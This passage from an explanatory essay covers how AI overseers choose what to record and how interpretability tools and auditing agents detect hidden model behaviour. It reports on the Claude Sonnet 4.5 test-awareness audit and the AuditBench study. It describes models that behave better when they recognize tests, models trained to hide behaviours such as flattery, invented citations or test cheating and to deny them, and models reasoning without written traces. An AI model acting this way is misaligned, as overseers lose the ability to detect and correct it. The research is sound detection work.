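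4. It chooses an action using only M and Y.

For an overseer of a coding agent, X could be the transcripts, M the summary, and Y the question someone asks later. The memory must allow the best possible action for every goal that might arise, while using as few bits as possible.

For the same reason as before, the smallest memory merges any two observations with the same posterior. Now take two observations with different posteriors, and suppose that at least one possible goal calls for different actions. An overseer that had merged them would choose wrongly in one of the two cases, so an optimal memory has to keep them apart. If such a goal exists for every pair of different posteriors, then

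M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

The memory and the posterior therefore divide the observations in the same way. By definition, the possible goals are varied enough when this is true.

### An example with two later goals

Suppose an overseer reads suspicious transcripts, and S is whether the agent misled its user. Given the transcript, the probability that the agent did so is 5%, 30%, 80% or 95%, and these four values are equally common. At each value, half the transcripts involve Python and half involve Java, and the language has no bearing on deception.

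The first possible goal is to decide which sessions a person should review. The overseer loses 1 point for a needless review and 9 for a missed deception, so a review is worthwhile when the probability of deception is above 10%. The second possible goal is to decide whether to withdraw the agent. Either mistake loses 1 point, so withdrawal is better when the probability is above 50%.

| Probability of deception | Review? | Withdraw? |
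|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | No |
| 30% | Yes | No |
| 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | Yes | Yes |

An overseer that knows it will face the review decision needs two entries, which carry 0.81 bits on average. For the withdrawal decision it also needs two, but they divide the transcripts differently and carry 1 bit. If it might face either decision, it needs three entries and 1.5 bits, a rate penalty of half a bit. It can ignore the programming language in every case.

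If the overseer prepared only for withdrawal and then has to decide about reviews, it can't tell the 5% transcripts from the 30% ones. Its best choice is to review them all, at an average loss of 0.825 points each. With the three-entry memory, it would review only the 30% transcripts, for an average loss of 0.575.

Three entries still hold less information than the full posterior, because neither goal requires distinguishing 80% from 95%. A third possible goal would require it, such as deciding whether to accuse the developer publicly, if a false accusation were nine times as bad as staying silent about a real deception. The overseer would then need all four entries, or 2 bits.

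### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that every later goal concerns S. These memories can't be used to find out whether deception is more common in Python projects, for example, because they all omit the programming language. An overseer could add the language and anything else that might matter to S, but S would then approach a complete description of the session. The transcript reveals most of that description, so the posterior would be nearly as long as the transcript. The overseer therefore doesn't have to guess the goal, but it still has to decide which system to describe.

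It also describes the smallest memory that loses nothing. An overseer with less memory than that must again trade errors against bits and guess which goals are likely. Another assumption is that the goal doesn't depend on what the overseer observed. In practice, questions often follow an incident visible in the record. If some questions arise only after certain observations, the overseer may be able to merge more observations. An overseer that stores only the posterior also can't recalculate it from better assumptions if its probabilities are wrong.

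A later analysis connected the result to Blackwell's order and corrected Wentworth's claim that the memory must store the posterior. Very different systems can have the same smallest memory. In the example, the entries could be A, B, C and D, and nobody could recover the probabilities from these letters without knowing the best action for each letter under each goal. Similarly, a real overseer's file of category labels is of little use to someone who doesn't have the rubric.

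### The case for choosing a goal first

Interpretability researchers disagree about how well they can predict which questions will matter. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from a stated aim and choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward the aim. They advise researchers to try the simplest methods first and use whichever does best on the task. They also allow open-ended exploration for a limited time, after which the findings have to prove useful on some task.

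Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the network's activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction itself could have caused misbehavior if the direction also carried concepts related to misalignment, though they doubt that it did.

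Nanda and colleagues' own work on SAEs is further evidence. They spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction error and sparsity, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. They concluded that SAEs are good for finding things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher with a specific question should build a dataset to answer it.

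### The case against relying on proxies

One objection is that a proxy may track the aim less well as researchers optimize for it (Goodhart's law). Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways their proxies could fail but, as a critic points out, they don't explain how to tell when a proxy no longer tracks the aim.

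*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that research judged by a metric will stop producing understanding. It says that methods that look inside a network need more resources than other methods, so researchers will keep only those that score better on the metric. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to translate a network's activity into words. The developers warn that the translation may describe things the activity doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace a statement to a particular part of the activity. These are weaknesses in one method, but the post gives no example of a discovery that researchers missed because they were pursuing a metric.

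Leo Gao argues for fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from outside with debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. With a proper debugger, a programmer can discover several wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail on future models.

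Gao's evidence is that circuits are getting simpler. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 chooses the right name. Gao's team now explains behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models trained to have few connections, so the comparison is uneven. Gao also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

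A pragmatist replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The theorem has the same difficulty, since a memory that could answer every question about a complicated system may be too large to keep.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes having an AI assistant choose what to record. One part compresses a network's activity into a short list of active concepts, and another answers questions using only that list. Developers first train both parts to predict the network's behavior on a large amount of web text, then to answer users' questions. This closely matches Wentworth's setup, with the activity as X, the list as M and the user's question as Y. Whether the list is good enough for an unexpected question depends on how varied the training was. The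 proposal assumes that a large enough assistant trained on enough data should come to understand the network completely, but nobody has shown this.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from trying to fully explain networks toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their names. The Sonnet audit supports the pragmatists when an overseer can name what it is looking for, and the pragmatists concede that broader tools help when it can't. Much of the remaining dispute is about how many of the important questions anyone can name in advance.

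### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI overseer does when nobody tells it what to look for. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods. This gave 56 target models, one for each combination of behavior and training methods.

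The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

Three of the tools change how the target produces text. Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. Text completion has it continue a passage outside any conversation. In the scaffolded version of each tool, another model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.

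| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

The gains came mostly from targets that had learned their behavior from documents. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

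Tools that looked inside the network raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it on targets with the stronger training against confessing. They could still help a lot in particular cases. In one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active features pointed it toward AI policy.

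Some tools revealed useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features related to the format of test inputs and outputs, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It gives critics of proxies a concrete example, because some tools that did well in quick tests of their output did not help in a full investigation. It also supports the pragmatists, who could answer that a more realistic task exposed the problem and that the simplest class of tools performed best.

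The investigators had some direction because they knew that each target had a planted behavior, whereas a real overseer doesn't know whether there is anything to find. They could also make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises on its own in ordinary training.

### Keeping the raw record

Saving the transcripts is the most direct way to prepare for questions that come up later, because the overseer can write a new summary from them. At about four characters per token, the transcripts of the 13-million-token research run described earlier would take up roughly 50 megabytes. Saving the model's internal activity would take far more space. A network the size of AuditBench's targets produces 8,192 numbers per token at each of 80 layers, so at two bytes per number, saving all of them for that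 run would take about 17 terabytes.

Keeping transcripts may be a bigger problem for privacy than for storage, since they can contain users' private code and messages. Each new question also requires rereading them. In Slater and colleagues' study of auditing tools, two audits were too long for one of the three judges to process. The auditors could consult more than a hundred of the target's past transcripts, with long passages truncated unless they asked for the full text. These transcripts helped little, but Slater and colleagues still expect that a capable auditor would benefit from them in a better format.

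A transcript also omits any reasoning the model didn't write down, and this gap is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company can recover some of this information by keeping a copy of the model, which investigators can question or examine later. AuditBench's investigators worked this way. But investigators can't use the copy to find out what happened in a past session unless the company also kept the inputs.

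### Using several overseers with different briefs

Overseers with different briefs can find different things. In AuditBench, Petri ran audits from 106 starting instructions, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. Investigators who could read summaries of these audits identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for investigators who could only chat with the model. Investigators with the summaries identified a hidden concern with animal welfare less often, in 37 runs compared with 60 for those with only chat.

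Passing one overseer's summary to another can also narrow the second overseer's search. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those who did not. Half of those who read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. Investigators without summaries almost never considered these ideas. Overseers may therefore do better to work separately and combine their reports at the end.

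Each additional overseer requires another full investigation, and somebody has to read and reconcile the reports. Some of the benefit may come from having a second try, so a company should compare the results of two different briefs with those of two runs of the same brief. Adding overseers also doesn't guarantee independent opinions. In Slater and colleagues' study, two of the three judges agreed with each other more closely than with the third, although all three came from different developers. The briefs will also miss any question that none of their writers thought of.

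### Adding an open-ended question

The easiest response is to add a sentence to a narrow brief asking for anything else that seems important. This can partly offset the narrow instructions, but the household robots given such a sentence also reported more patterns that weren't there. Somebody has to check every extra report, and vague ones take more work to check. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which used AuditBench's investigator to look for hidden preferences, gave no credit for a conclusion such as "the model seems biased". The investigator had to name the preference, even though its instructions said only that there might be one.

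An open question also doesn't help if the overseer never collects the relevant evidence. In AuditBench, investigators that could only chat with the model reliably found flattery, which appears in ordinary replies. They rarely found the model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, because it behaved normally with everyone else. With scaffolded user sampling, that model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies, and the investigator found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

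Even when the transcript already contains the evidence, the narrow question can distract the overseer from it, as the three hypotheses seem to have distracted students from the gorilla in their data. A company could avoid this by asking the open question in a separate session, though this requires a second full reading of the transcript.
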